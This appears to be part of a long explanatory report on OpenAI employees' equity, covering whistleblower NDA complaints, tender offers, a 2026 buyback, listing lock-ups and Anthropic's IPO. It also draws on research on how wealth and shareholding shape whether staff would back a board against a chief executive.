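In June 2024 whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments. US securities rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations to the SEC. On 1 July the whistleblowers sent a follow-up letter to the SEC's chairman.

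Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) reports allegations that employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to give up any government payment for whistleblowing. The second term mattered to employees with equity because a whistleblower award from the SEC is one of the few sums that might make up for a lost stake in the company. In large cases, the SEC can pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects.

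Senator Chuck Grassley's office passed the letter to reporters. In a statement reported in the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, he said OpenAI's policies seemed to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August about the company's employment and severance agreements. In a separate letter, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) raised the threat to vested equity.

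The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). The Post could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation, and it is unclear whether the complaint led to any penalty. The changes that mattered most to equity holders came earlier, in May and June, after the press published the terms and staff objected to them.

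### After the conversion to shares

OpenAI made its promises about units, which the recapitalization replaced with shares sixteen months later. It is uncertain whether any of the old powers carried over to the shares. The company's charter is public, but private companies usually put repurchase rights and limits on selling in their bylaws or in the agreements employees accept with each grant, and they seldom publish those agreements.

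Cancelling vested equity for nothing would probably be harder now that staff own shares instead of contractual claims. A company right to repurchase shares could more easily have survived the conversion, because Delaware law lets a company enforce one against holders who agreed to it. A cautious employee would check her grant agreement for such a right, and for any clause that lets her sell only if she complies with company policies. OpenAI's 2024 promises would help her argue her case, but they referred to documents for a kind of equity that no longer exists.

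Restrictions on selling shares remain. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left in July 2026 after eight months, said in *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) that he held about $700,000 in shares and could not legally sell them until OpenAI went public and a further lock-up period on insider sales ended. The day after announcing his departure, he wrote publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued, which the old exit agreement would probably have forbidden him to say.

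## The right to sell: tender offers, the 2026 buyback and a future listing

Andrew Ho still had his vested shares but could not turn them into cash. While OpenAI remains private, employees can sell their equity mainly through tender offers, which the company arranges, limits and can decline to hold. Selling reduces an employee's exposure to the share price but does not change what she would forfeit by leaving. The rules on who may sell therefore determine which employees can reduce that exposure before a dispute puts the share price at risk.

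### How a tender offer works

The best-documented example is the sale to SoftBank in late 2024. OpenAI and SoftBank first settled on $210 a share, in line with the valuation from a funding round that October, according to Goldman. SoftBank agreed to spend up to $1.6 billion. Employees could sell at the offered price or keep their shares.

OpenAI, which had more than 2,000 staff, also decided who could sell and how much. Roughly 400 current and former employees qualified, and each could sell up to $10 million of vested stock. Together they held about $2 billion of eligible stock, an average of $5 million each.

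Holders had until 24 December to choose an amount. US securities rules require a company to keep such an offer open for at least 20 business days, so holders have some time to get advice.

If holders offered more stock than SoftBank had agreed to buy, current employees had priority. If everyone had offered all their stock, former employees would have been left with $400 million unsold, although OpenAI's rules guaranteed each of them the chance to sell at least $2 million.

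The buyer pays only at the end. Until then, the company can usually withdraw the offer, and the buyer can back out if the contract's conditions are not met. Thrive and its partners had not yet paid when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, so that sale became part of the dispute.

The price in a tender offer can differ from the price in a funding round, even at the same time. In August 2025 OpenAI was still raising money at a $300 billion valuation while staff prepared to sell shares at a $500 billion valuation (Clark, 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*). In a funding round the company sells new shares and keeps the money, while in a tender offer the money goes to the people selling. OpenAI did not let its investors sell in the 2025 offer, so employees did not have to compete with them for buyers.

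### The sales so far

| Date | Valuation | Total | Buyer | Who could sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | About $27 billion | Not public | Outside investors | Some employees |
| Planned for late 2023 | $86 billion | $1 billion or more planned | Group led by Thrive Capital | Employees, and later former employees too |
| Late 2024 | $157 billion | About $1.5 billion | SoftBank | Current and former employees with grants over two years old, up to $10 million each |
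| By August 2025 | $300 billion | $1 billion | SoftBank | Employees; other terms not public |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX and T. Rowe Price | Current and former employees after two years, up to $30 million each |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | OpenAI | Current and former employees; limit not public |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The Information reported the early 2023 valuation but could not learn the size of the sale, and Thrive's investment that year at a $29 billion valuation may have been part of that sale. The $1.6 billion given for SoftBank's late 2024 purchase was a maximum, and Sharecast News (2025) puts the completed transaction at $1.5 billion.

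Accounts of the October 2025 sale conflict more seriously. The Cryptonomist's *$6.6B OpenAI secondary share sale values the company at $852B* (2026) reports that more than 600 people sold shares and 75 of them reached the $30 million limit, but it gives the wrong valuation. Reports from the day the news broke, including Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025), give $500 billion. OpenAI reached $852 billion only with the funding round it completed the following March. *IPO前再套现*, an article by 李 on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, gives the right total but dates the sale to October 2024.

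The table is also incomplete. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites a count by The Information of at least eight OpenAI sales in five years, which had paid employees more than $9 billion by June 2026. The table includes only five of them. The three large sales from late 2024 to October 2025 total $9.1 billion, so the missing ones were probably small or early. The August buyback brings the total to more than $16 billion.

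That money went to fairly few people. If 75 sellers took $30 million each in October 2025, they received $2.25 billion, about a third of the total, and the other 525 or so averaged a little over $8 million. OpenAI had around 3,000 employees that summer, and most of them received nothing from the sale.

### Two years before anyone can sell

Most of those people had joined too recently. Press reports describe OpenAI's two-year rule in slightly different ways. Goldman reported that sellers in 2024 needed grants more than two years old, while Clark wrote that sellers in 2025 needed two years at the company. Particle.news' *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation* refers to people who had held their shares for more than two years.

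The wording could greatly affect how many shares someone can sell. Under either of the first two versions, the engineer who left after thirty months could offer all 3,000 of her vested shares, up to the dollar limit. If the two years ran from the day each share vested, she could offer only the 600 that vested in her first six months. The first two versions differ for people with newer grants. Someone who had worked at OpenAI for five years would still have to wait to sell shares from last year's grant under Goldman's version, but not under Clark's.

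Ho's situation suggests that a similar rule still applied in 2026. OpenAI bought shares from former employees the month after he left, but his eight months there were apparently too few for him to qualify.

Because OpenAI has grown quickly, the two-year rule excludes most of its staff at any given time. Employees with two years' service in October 2025 had joined by October 2023, when the company had fewer than 800 employees, so at least three-quarters of the workforce could not sell. Now that the vesting cliff has ended, a new recruit can own shares within months, but she may have to wait until her third year to sell any. Until then, each vesting date increases her financial exposure to the company.

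In some sales before June 2024, former employees could sell only $2 million of equity while current staff could sell $10 million, which could make resigning much more expensive. If the long-serving engineer with $20 million vested had resigned just before one of those sales instead of just after it, she would have kept an extra $8 million in OpenAI equity. If the price had then halved, she would have lost an extra $4 million. Resigning would already have cost her $4 million in unvested equity, so the timing could have doubled her loss.

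When OpenAI equalised the limits, the old $2 million ceiling became a guaranteed minimum. People with a lot of vested equity now lose less money by resigning, because they can usually still sell on nearly the same terms if there are enough buyers.

### Who gains when the company controls the timing

An employee who wants cash for a house, or for a year without a salary, must wait until OpenAI holds a share sale. She may put off challenging management until then, even if nobody has threatened her. Executives negotiate the sale with investors, so staff tend to associate a good sale with the chief executive who attracted the buyers. If directors dismiss him, they may seem to put the next sale at risk, whatever they say about it.

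Staff have few ways to sell their shares without the company's approval. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been cracking down on unauthorised sales, including transfers through special investment vehicles, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

Management would find it hard to stop holding sales, though. Employees can owe tax on stock they can't yet sell, and Fortune (2025) described the October sale as a way to help staff turn down offers like Meta's. Javier Avalos, head of the private-markets data company Caplight, told The Information that once employees have been fully vested for a while, "you start to feel a lot of pressure to provide liquidity". Much of that pressure comes from people who could easily leave for a rival, so regular sales are partly evidence of employees' bargaining power.

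Cancelling a sale is also a poor way to punish critics, because it hurts loyal employees just as much. OpenAI has also promised not to set lower sale limits for people who leave. Choosing the date of a sale is probably more useful to management than being able to cancel it, because an announced sale gives everyone a reason to avoid trouble until it closes.

The directors could use the same power. Under Delaware law, the board has the final say on whether a company buys its own shares. A board that had just dismissed the chief executive could promise to complete a sale already under way, or offer a new one. It would still need finance staff to carry out the purchase, enough cash to pay for it, and a price it could defend after the dismissal.

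### What selling does to the two losses

The engineer in the earlier example has $20 million vested and $4 million unvested, so she loses $12 million if the share price halves. If she first sells $10 million of vested equity in a tender offer, she has $14 million left in OpenAI, and the same fall costs her $7 million. She still forfeits $4 million if she resigns, because she could sell only vested equity.

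The table shows other amounts, before tax. The $2 million sale matches the old limit for former employees, and the October 2025 limit of $30 million would have let her sell her entire vested holding.

| Sells | Keeps in OpenAI equity | Loses if the price halves | Forfeits by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $24 million | $12 million | $4 million |
| $2 million | $22 million | $11 million | $4 million |
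| $10 million | $14 million | $7 million | $4 million |
| $20 million | $4 million | $2 million | $4 million |

Once the engineer has sold more than $16 million of her shares, she would lose less if the price halved than if she resigned. In November 2023, long-serving staff had far more to lose from a collapse than from leaving. If she had sold everything she could in October 2025, the reverse would have been true for her. She would have little financial reason to sign a letter demanding that the board reverse a decision, and she would still lose $4 million if she resigned over it.

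A rising share price can undo the protection quite quickly. Between the October 2025 sale and the funding round the following spring, OpenAI's value before new money rose from $500 billion to $730 billion. If her shares rose in proportion, the $14 million she kept became about $20.4 million. A halved price would then have cost her $10.2 million, nearly as much as before she sold anything. She would also have had $10 million in cash, which would have left her much better off, but she would have had to keep selling to limit her exposure. Her unvested equity would have grown from $4 million to about $5.8 million if none of it had vested in the meantime.

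### Why a third of the October 2025 ceiling went unused

OpenAI authorised up to $10.3 billion of sales in October 2025, according to Sharecast News, and holders sold $6.6 billion. The simplest explanation for the gap is that many expected the price to rise. The valuation had risen from $157 billion to $500 billion in a year, and Altman had already announced the conversion to ordinary stock, which would remove the cap on holders' gains. Those with old units close to the cap had a particularly good reason to wait a few more weeks.

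If that was their reasoning, they gained by waiting, because $3.7 billion of unsold stock would have been worth about $5.4 billion at the price investors paid the following spring. Anthropic's staff may have made a similar calculation. Their sale in early 2026 raised less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly been willing to spend, and 金融界 suggests that some employees thought they would do better after a listing.

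But the ceiling may explain part of the gap. OpenAI first planned a sale of about $6 billion and later raised the ceiling. Employees sold 10 per cent more than originally planned. Companies can authorise more than they expect employees to sell so that everyone who wants to sell can do so in full.

The $30 million limit may have mattered too, depending on how OpenAI arrived at $10.3 billion. If that was the total everyone could sell within their personal limits, the figure already accounts for the limit, and people chose to sell less. If it was the amount investors were ready to buy, the 75 people who hit the limit might have sold more, which would explain some of the gap.

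Few eligible people seem to have sold nothing. Given the company's size two years earlier, probably fewer than a thousand current and former employees qualified, and more than 600 of them sold shares. Most of the unsold stock must therefore have belonged to people who sold only part of what they were allowed to. Someone who has just received $8 million may not feel much need for another $5 million, especially with a large tax bill on the first sum. Those who kept shares remained exposed to changes in their value, though many could have reduced that exposure by selling more.

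### The August 2026 buyback

In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, instead of finding outside investors to buy them (Bloomberg, summarised in CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*). It had planned the purchase since its March funding round and paid the share price from that round.

Press accounts gave two valuations for the sale, $730 billion beforehand and $852 billion afterwards. Both imply the same share price, because the second only adds the $122 billion that investors agreed to put in during the round.

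OpenAI paid for the buyback from its own balance sheet, according to 赵's *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口*. This was a considerable expense, a little under twice the $3.7 billion of cash OpenAI had used in the first quarter of the year. The March round came to $122 billion, but $35 billion of that depended on OpenAI listing or reaching a technical milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

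When OpenAI buys back employees' shares, holders who don't sell end up with a slightly larger percentage of the company, whereas a sale to SoftBank leaves their percentages unchanged. The effect was small because the $7 billion buyback was only 0.8 per cent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. It would have raised the Foundation's estimated stake from 22 to about 22.2 per cent and reduced the reported stake of current and former employees by a little over half a percentage point.

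The remaining shareholders, including employees who kept their shares, also bear the risk that the company overpaid by buying at an $852 billion valuation. The employees who sold lost out if that valuation was too low. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking by October, shares that an employee sold for $10 million in August would be worth roughly $16 million.

In a buyback the company buys the shares itself, so there is no outside buyer who might withdraw. In 2023 the directors could not have made Thrive go ahead with its purchase after they dismissed Altman. Directors in a similar position during a buyback could order the company to pay as promised, which would deal with one of the most urgent reasons for staff to revolt. But they could hardly do so if most of the workforce were about to leave. The company would be spending billions in cash it badly needed, at a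 price that assumed the staff would stay, and other shareholders would probably object.

### What a listing would change

In August 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that the company "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing two months earlier. Friar called the listing "another fundraise" and said the money raised in March gave OpenAI flexibility over the date.

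Valuation also affected the timing of the listing. Advisers had offered Altman a choice between waiting until 2027 and listing in 2026 at a lower valuation, 金融界 reported, and he rejected anything below $1 trillion. The advisers were worried by the large swings in the share price of Musk's rocket company SpaceX after it listed that year. Employees waiting to sell had no say in the decision. However, Amazon's conditional $35 billion gives OpenAI a reason not to delay indefinitely.

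Employees would have to wait to sell their shares after a listing. Companies and their banks normally impose a lock-up, a period during which insiders may not sell, to prevent a sudden increase in shares for sale from pushing the price down. It usually lasts 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. If OpenAI listed on 1 July 2027 with a 180-day lock-up, its employees could start selling on 28 December.

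After that, they would no longer need the company to find a buyer. According to a model prospectus by the law firm Cooley, a listed company usually registers the shares in its staff plans with the regulator, and employees can then sell vested shares on the market. The two-year rule and the dollar limits would serve little purpose, and former employees would no longer rank behind current staff when buyers wanted fewer shares than were on offer.

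After a listing, employees could also see within minutes of an announcement how far a boardroom dispute had lowered the value of their shares. In November 2023 they had to guess from rumours about one share sale how far the value of their units might fall. During the lock-up, employees could not sell as the price fell, which would make those months a bad time for a board to start a dispute. After the lock-up, an employee who disliked a decision could sell her shares and stay in her job, but insider-trading law would stop anyone who knew about a planned dismissal from selling before it was made public.

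### Anthropic's first weeks on the market

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.1 trillion. Its roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, but the typical employee probably had much less, because founders and early staff usually own far more than recent recruits.

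Anthropic had considered longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. The one it chose begins to lift almost immediately and ends after about a year. Employees, former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could together sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which cites the prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) adds that the filing capped these early sales at 10 per cent of the group's locked-up holdings.

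The group must therefore hold about 3.15 billion shares and rights to shares, worth around $261 billion at the offering price. Compton's figure covers only current employees, but it is close enough to this one to make both believable.

Shareholders can sell more on a fixed timetable:

| When | Shares released, up to |
|---|---|
| First trading day | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
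| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| After the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

Further releases follow each set of results until no restrictions remain. The rows after the first are not limited to staff.

Under these terms, OpenAI's long-serving engineer could have sold only a tenth of her $24 million, or $2.4 million, on the first day. If the share price had then halved, that sale would have reduced her loss from $12 million to $10.8 million. In the October 2025 tender offer, she could have sold all $20 million of her vested equity. A listing eventually gives employees more freedom to sell than any tender offer, but they may be able to sell less in the first few months.

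The price is also much less certain than in a tender offer, where sellers know what they will receive before they commit. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). Three trading days later they fell to $75.61 before closing at $81.91, below the offering price (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). Someone with $44 million in shares at the first day's close would have lost about $7 million by then, and most of those shares were locked up. The price had recovered to $91.88 by 4 December (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026).

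Employees who hold their shares after a listing risk a fall in the price. Pau reports in *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that shares in the chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing. At SpaceX, the end of the first lock-up more than doubled the number of shares the public could trade. Large releases of shares don't always lower the price, but employees who plan to sell after one will be competing with many colleagues doing the same.

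A company can keep some control over employees' share sales even after the lock-up ends. Listed companies usually forbid staff to trade in the weeks before results. Anthropic has discussed requiring every employee to sell through a preset plan, which fixes the timing, amount and price in advance, according to AskFuzz's account of reporting by The Information. It is not known whether Anthropic adopted this requirement. Executives commonly use such plans to avoid accusations of insider trading. If OpenAI required them for all staff, an employee alarmed by a boardroom dispute could sell only under the plan she had set up months earlier.

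## Would richer employees be freer to back a board?

An engineer who has sold $10 million of OpenAI equity can go a long time without a salary, but she probably still owns shares worth millions. If the directors overruled or dismissed the chief executive, her savings could make it easier to back them, though she might still oppose them to protect the value of her shares.

One argument starts from the cash:

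- Money in the bank makes an employee less dependent on her job.
- An employee who depends less on her job can disagree with her managers more safely.
- Employees who can disagree safely are freer to support a board against management.

The opposing argument starts from the shares she has kept:

- Most of what OpenAI's staff own is still in the company's shares.
- A fight between the board and management lowers the share price.
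- Staff will therefore side with whoever seems likelier to protect the price, which usually means management.

Both arguments could be true of the same person, so the amounts matter. Researchers have tested parts of each argument, but never on a company with OpenAI's structure.

### What people do with sudden money

Employees who sold a lot of equity may have differed from their colleagues before they sold, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of the money. Lotteries avoid this problem. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) used official records to track the earnings and employment of about 200,000 players of three Swedish lotteries. They compared players who had the same chance of winning each prize, so only luck determined how much each one won.

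A prize of 1 million kronor (about $140,000), roughly five years of the average player's earnings, reduced winners' annual earnings by about 5.5 per cent. The effect began almost immediately and lasted more than ten years. The share of winners in work fell by about two percentage points, but most of the drop in earnings came from people working shorter hours, on average 1.3 fewer a week. Winners were no more likely than other players to change employer, occupation or industry.

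This supports the claim that money makes people less dependent on work, but the effect is small. If OpenAI's staff responded in the same way, they would work slightly shorter weeks after a tender offer, and very few would resign.

Most OpenAI sellers also received less, relative to their pay, than a Swede who won a million kronor. For example, an engineer who earns $2 million a year in salary and equity might keep $4 million after tax, or two years' pay, from a sale of $8 million, which was roughly the average in October 2025 for people below the $30 million limit.

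In another way, she is much richer than the lottery winners. At a 3 per cent return, $4 million produces $120,000 a year indefinitely, which many people could live on. A million kronor would produce about $4,000. Cesarini and colleagues found little sign that larger prizes had disproportionate effects, but the lump-sum prizes in their scratch-card lottery went no higher than 5 million kronor, about $700,000. Their study therefore provides little evidence about people who never need to work again. The average player was also 49. Many AI researchers would keep doing similar work whether or not they needed the pay.

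The Swedish records also don't cover how winners behaved at work. Some may have started contradicting their managers, but if they kept the same job and hours, the records would not show it.

### Inventors after a stock market listing

A closer comparison is with skilled staff at technology companies that have just gone public. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) found that such companies lost many of their best inventors. He compared companies that completed a listing with others that filed for one and then withdrew. Weaker companies may have withdrawn more often, so he used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing. A fall in the index led some companies to cancel, and it was unlikely to be related to the quality of their research.

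A 2011 draft of Bernstein's paper covers 1,478 completed listings and 323 withdrawn ones. Inventors at companies that went public were 18 per cent more likely to leave within five years. Those who stayed produced patents that were cited 48 per cent less often.

New wealth is an obvious explanation. Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford's business school, noted that top inventors often become millionaires overnight when their company goes public. Google warned in its prospectus that senior employees whose first option grants had fully vested might not have "sufficient financial incentives to stay with us".

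But Bernstein had no data on what inventors earned or owned, so he could not test this explanation. He traced inventors through their patents and counted someone as having left only if she later patented something at another company. He would therefore have missed inventors who retired on their shares, the people this explanation fits best. The people he counted as leaving had moved to other employers, which the Swedish winners showed no tendency to do.

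Bernstein also found that inventors were about 11 per cent more likely to leave after a listing if someone other than the chief executive chaired the board, but no more likely to leave if the chief executive was chair. Wealth does not easily explain the difference, because inventors presumably got rich at both kinds of company. He suggests that chief executives with less control over the board worry more about the share price after a listing and choose safer projects, which drives ambitious inventors away. He had fewer companies for this comparison and calls the evidence suggestive. OpenAI has a separate chair, Bret Taylor, so if Bernstein is right, a listing could lead its researchers to leave whether or not they have sold any shares.

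### Leaving is different from backing the board

Even if cash made employees much more willing to leave, this would not show that they would support a board. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them more likely to stay and try to change it.

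Hirschman generally assumed that people lose nothing by leaving an organization (exit), while complaining (voice) takes time and effort. An OpenAI engineer with $4 million in unvested equity, however, forfeits it by resigning, and she loses nothing by objecting in a meeting unless a manager punishes her for it.

Cash makes losing the $4 million easier to bear, though it does not reduce the amount. She might then speak up, since she could cope with being dismissed, or she might equally resign. Hirschman warned that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about an organisation's decline may be the first to go. A safety researcher with $10 million who thinks management is reckless could leave and start a charity next month. The directors would then have one fewer sympathiser inside the company, and her replacement might see no problem.

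Being able to leave also gives employees more influence, since managers and directors listen more carefully to people who might go. But this helps whichever side the employee is on. In November 2023, staff threatened to leave to defeat the board. If each of them had $10 million in the bank, the directors would have had even more reason to believe the threat.

Backing the board mostly means staying at work and refusing to sign the next letter against it. An employee who refuses risks losing her job and her unvested equity if management wins. Savings make that risk easier to take, but they do not affect whether she thinks the directors are right. An employee who admires Altman can use the same savings to leave with him.

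Hirschman later suggested that taking part in a cause can be a benefit in itself, so people don't always see voice as a burden. This may apply more to people who no longer worry about money. But an OpenAI employee could see either the board's mission or the chief executive's plans as her cause.

### Does equity make staff protect management?

The opposing argument starts from the premise that employees still hold much more equity than they have sold, which is true of the staff as a whole. By August 2026, current and former employees had sold a little over $16 billion of equity. If reports of their combined stake are right, they still held around $180 billion, more than ten times as much. But a large part of this belongs to a few founders and early employees, and many individuals have sold most of what they were allowed to.

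There is less evidence that a fight would lower the share price, because the staff's own threat to leave helped put the 2023 tender offer at risk.

Research on fraud offers some evidence on whether employees with equity protect management. Exaggerating profits usually raises a company's share price until someone exposes the fraud, so an employee with stock options loses money by reporting it. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined whether companies that misreported their finances gave ordinary staff more options, and whether those options kept staff quiet.

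They took their cases from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2011. According to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016), the sample contained 784 cases at 663 companies, which the researchers compared with large companies that had not been accused of misreporting. Fortune (2017) reported that the accused companies granted 14 per cent more options than the comparison companies during the alleged misreporting, and that their grants fell by 32 per cent once it stopped.

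The comparison among the accused companies is more relevant to OpenAI. Companies where no employee blew the whistle had granted ordinary staff options over an average of 2.44 per cent of their shares, compared with 1.37 per cent at companies where an employee did.

Shivaram Rajgopal, one of the researchers, concluded that even a small increase in stock-based pay can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing. The data do not fully support a claim this firm. Managers did not grant options at random, and a company with happier staff or faster growth might have granted more options and had fewer whistle-blowers without the options discouraging anyone from reporting. Some employees at the companies without whistle-blowers may not have known about the misreporting. In a published discussion of the paper, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and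 said further work was needed to rule out other explanations.

People who hold options also have more reason to protect the share price than OpenAI's staff, who hold shares, because a modest fall can make an option worthless while a share keeps most of its value.

A whistle-blower also has to start a dispute, while an OpenAI employee would probably learn of one from the news. Keeping quiet protects management at an ordinary company, but it helps the board if directors have already dismissed the chief executive and staff go on working. Equity might therefore discourage an employee from exposing a problem to the directors, yet have a different effect once they have acted on it.

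### Workers and managers as allies

In a hostile takeover, an outsider tries to buy a company against its managers' wishes. Pagano and Volpin (2005), in *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control*, model how managers and workers become natural allies against one when the managers benefit greatly from running the company but own little of it. Such managers can pay staff generously because the shareholders bear nearly all the cost. The high wages make the company less attractive to a buyer, who would inherit the contracts. The workers know that a new owner might cut their pay, so they resist the takeover by lobbying against it or refusing to sell their own shares to the buyer.

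Some of this describes OpenAI well. Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company. New grants to staff reduce the percentage held by the Foundation and investors, but a chief executive without shares loses nothing. Meta's offers were reason enough to raise pay in 2025, though, so the raises don't show that he was being generous in order to win allies.

In 2006 the finance scholar Joshua Rauh looked for evidence that managers use employees' shares as a defence against takeovers. He found that American companies were less likely to be taken over when their staff held more company stock through pension plans. He also studied what happened after Delaware's courts confirmed in the mid-1990s that a company could combine two strong legal defences: a poison pill, which threatens a hostile buyer with a large issue of cheap new shares, and a staggered board, on which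 only some directors face election each year. If managers had been relying on employees to resist takeovers, those at companies incorporated in Delaware now needed them less. Employee ownership through pension plans did fall significantly at these companies, apparently because of the ones with staggered boards.

Park, in *Company Stock in Defined Contribution Plans*, found that management's proposals won more votes at companies whose pension plans held more of their stock for employees. *Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions* found that where employees had substantial voting rights, managers could make acquisitions that reduced the company's value with little fear of being replaced. But employees backed managers only if the managers treated them well.

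These studies suggest that staff often side with management, but for a different reason from the one in the argument about OpenAI's share price. The alliances that Pagano and Volpin describe are between managers and employees who want to keep their jobs and pay, sometimes at a cost to themselves as shareholders. A hostile buyer normally offers more than the market price. If a buyer offered 30 per cent extra for an engineer's $20 million in vested shares, she would give up $6 million by refusing to sell.

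A nonprofit board that dismisses a chief executive creates a different situation:

| | Hostile takeover | Dismissal by OpenAI's board |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect on employees' shares | Usually a gain, because the buyer pays extra | Possibly a loss, and nobody offers to buy |
| Threat to jobs and pay | The buyer may cut both to make the purchase pay | The directors need the staff to stay |
| How employees can resist | Keep their shares, vote or lobby | Threaten to stop working |
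| Who decides | Mostly the shareholders | Directors whom the Foundation appoints |

Owning more shares gives OpenAI staff a stronger motive to defend the chief executive but hardly any more power to do so.

In the takeover research, employees were often defending their pay, which a board can help protect. If employees support whoever treats them well, directors could promise on the first day of a dispute to honour every grant, keep to the vesting schedule and go ahead with any planned tender offer. They could not, however, promise a share price.

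### Three employees in the same dispute

The combined effect of these pressures depends on what an employee owns and what she has sold. Three hypothetical engineers each have $4 million in unvested equity. Two have been at OpenAI for years and each had $20 million in vested equity before the sales. One sold all of it and has $10 million in the bank after tax. The other sold $2 million and has $1 million in the bank after tax. The third joined recently and has no vested equity and $500,000 in savings. The table counts their equity before tax.

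| | Cash | Equity | Forfeits by leaving | Loses if the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-serving, sold most | $10 million | $4 million | $4 million, or 29% of what she has | $2 million, or 14% |
| Long-serving, kept most | $1 million | $22 million | $4 million, or 17% | $11 million, or 48% |
| Recent hire | $500,000 | $4 million | $4 million, or 89% | $2 million, or 44% |

An employee's exposure outweighs her forfeiture when the price falls by a greater percentage than the percentage of her equity that is unvested. For the engineer who kept most of her shares, that means a fall of more than 18 per cent. It never happens for the other two, because all their equity is unvested.

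*The engineer who sold most of her shares* has the least at stake. Forfeiture is her larger potential loss, but she could give up the whole $4 million and still have $10 million. If the directors dismiss the chief executive, she has little financial reason to demand his return, and little to fear from annoying him if he comes back. The argument that cash makes staff freer applies best to her, provided "freer" means only that she can follow her own judgment. Her money gives her no reason to support the board if she thinks it has behaved foolishly.

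*The engineer who kept most of her shares* has much more to fear from a fall in the share price than from losing her job. If a dismissal by the board cut the price by a third, she would lose about $7.3 million. She will want the dispute to end quickly, in favour of whichever side she thinks investors prefer. If that is management, she has good reason to sign a letter threatening to walk out, but far less reason to do it, since a walkout could destroy her $22 million. Directors who understood this might doubt her threat, but testing it on several hundred people at once would be dangerous.

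Employees like her may also have kept their shares because they believed in the company's leaders. Some of those who sold may already have had doubts about them, so if sellers turned out to be more sympathetic to a future board, the cash would not necessarily be the reason.

*The recent hire* has the most to lose by leaving, relative to what she owns. She might lose as much by being dismissed, so she will be reluctant to offend whoever is likely to be running OpenAI in a month. In 2023 that soon looked like Altman. If the directors seemed certain to win, the same caution would lead her to keep working, and they would need nothing more from her.

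She could also be the easiest of the three to hire away. OpenAI set her grant when its valuation was already high, so her $4 million is roughly what someone like her can get elsewhere. A rival could match it without paying for years of growth in OpenAI's share price. If that price halved, the rival would need to offer only $2 million to replace her unvested equity. Because she has nothing vested, she would leave with no OpenAI shares, while the engineer with $18 million in vested shares would still be exposed to OpenAI's share price wherever she worked.

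A board could respond by topping up the grants of people who had joined when the share price was high. If unvested equity across the company is worth about $12 billion and the share price halves, restoring the lost value would take $6 billion in new shares, or 1.4 per cent of a company whose value had fallen from $852 billion to $426 billion. This would dilute existing shareholders, including the Foundation, but they would lose much more if the staff left. The directors would need to announce the grants within hours, though, and the people who normally arrange them might have signed the letter.

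Tender offers have made a few hundred people financially independent, some of whom have since left OpenAI, while most of the workforce joined too recently to sell any shares. Since a threat to resign together works only if most of the staff join it, recent hires could decide whether the next one succeeds. The independent minority might still influence them considerably, because it includes some of the most senior researchers.

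### When management is the threat to the share price

This assumes that the board's action lowers the share price. But the chief executive might be endangering the price by hiding a serious safety failure, misleading investors or taking a legal risk that could cost the company billions. Employees with a lot of equity would then have a financial reason to support directors who stepped in.

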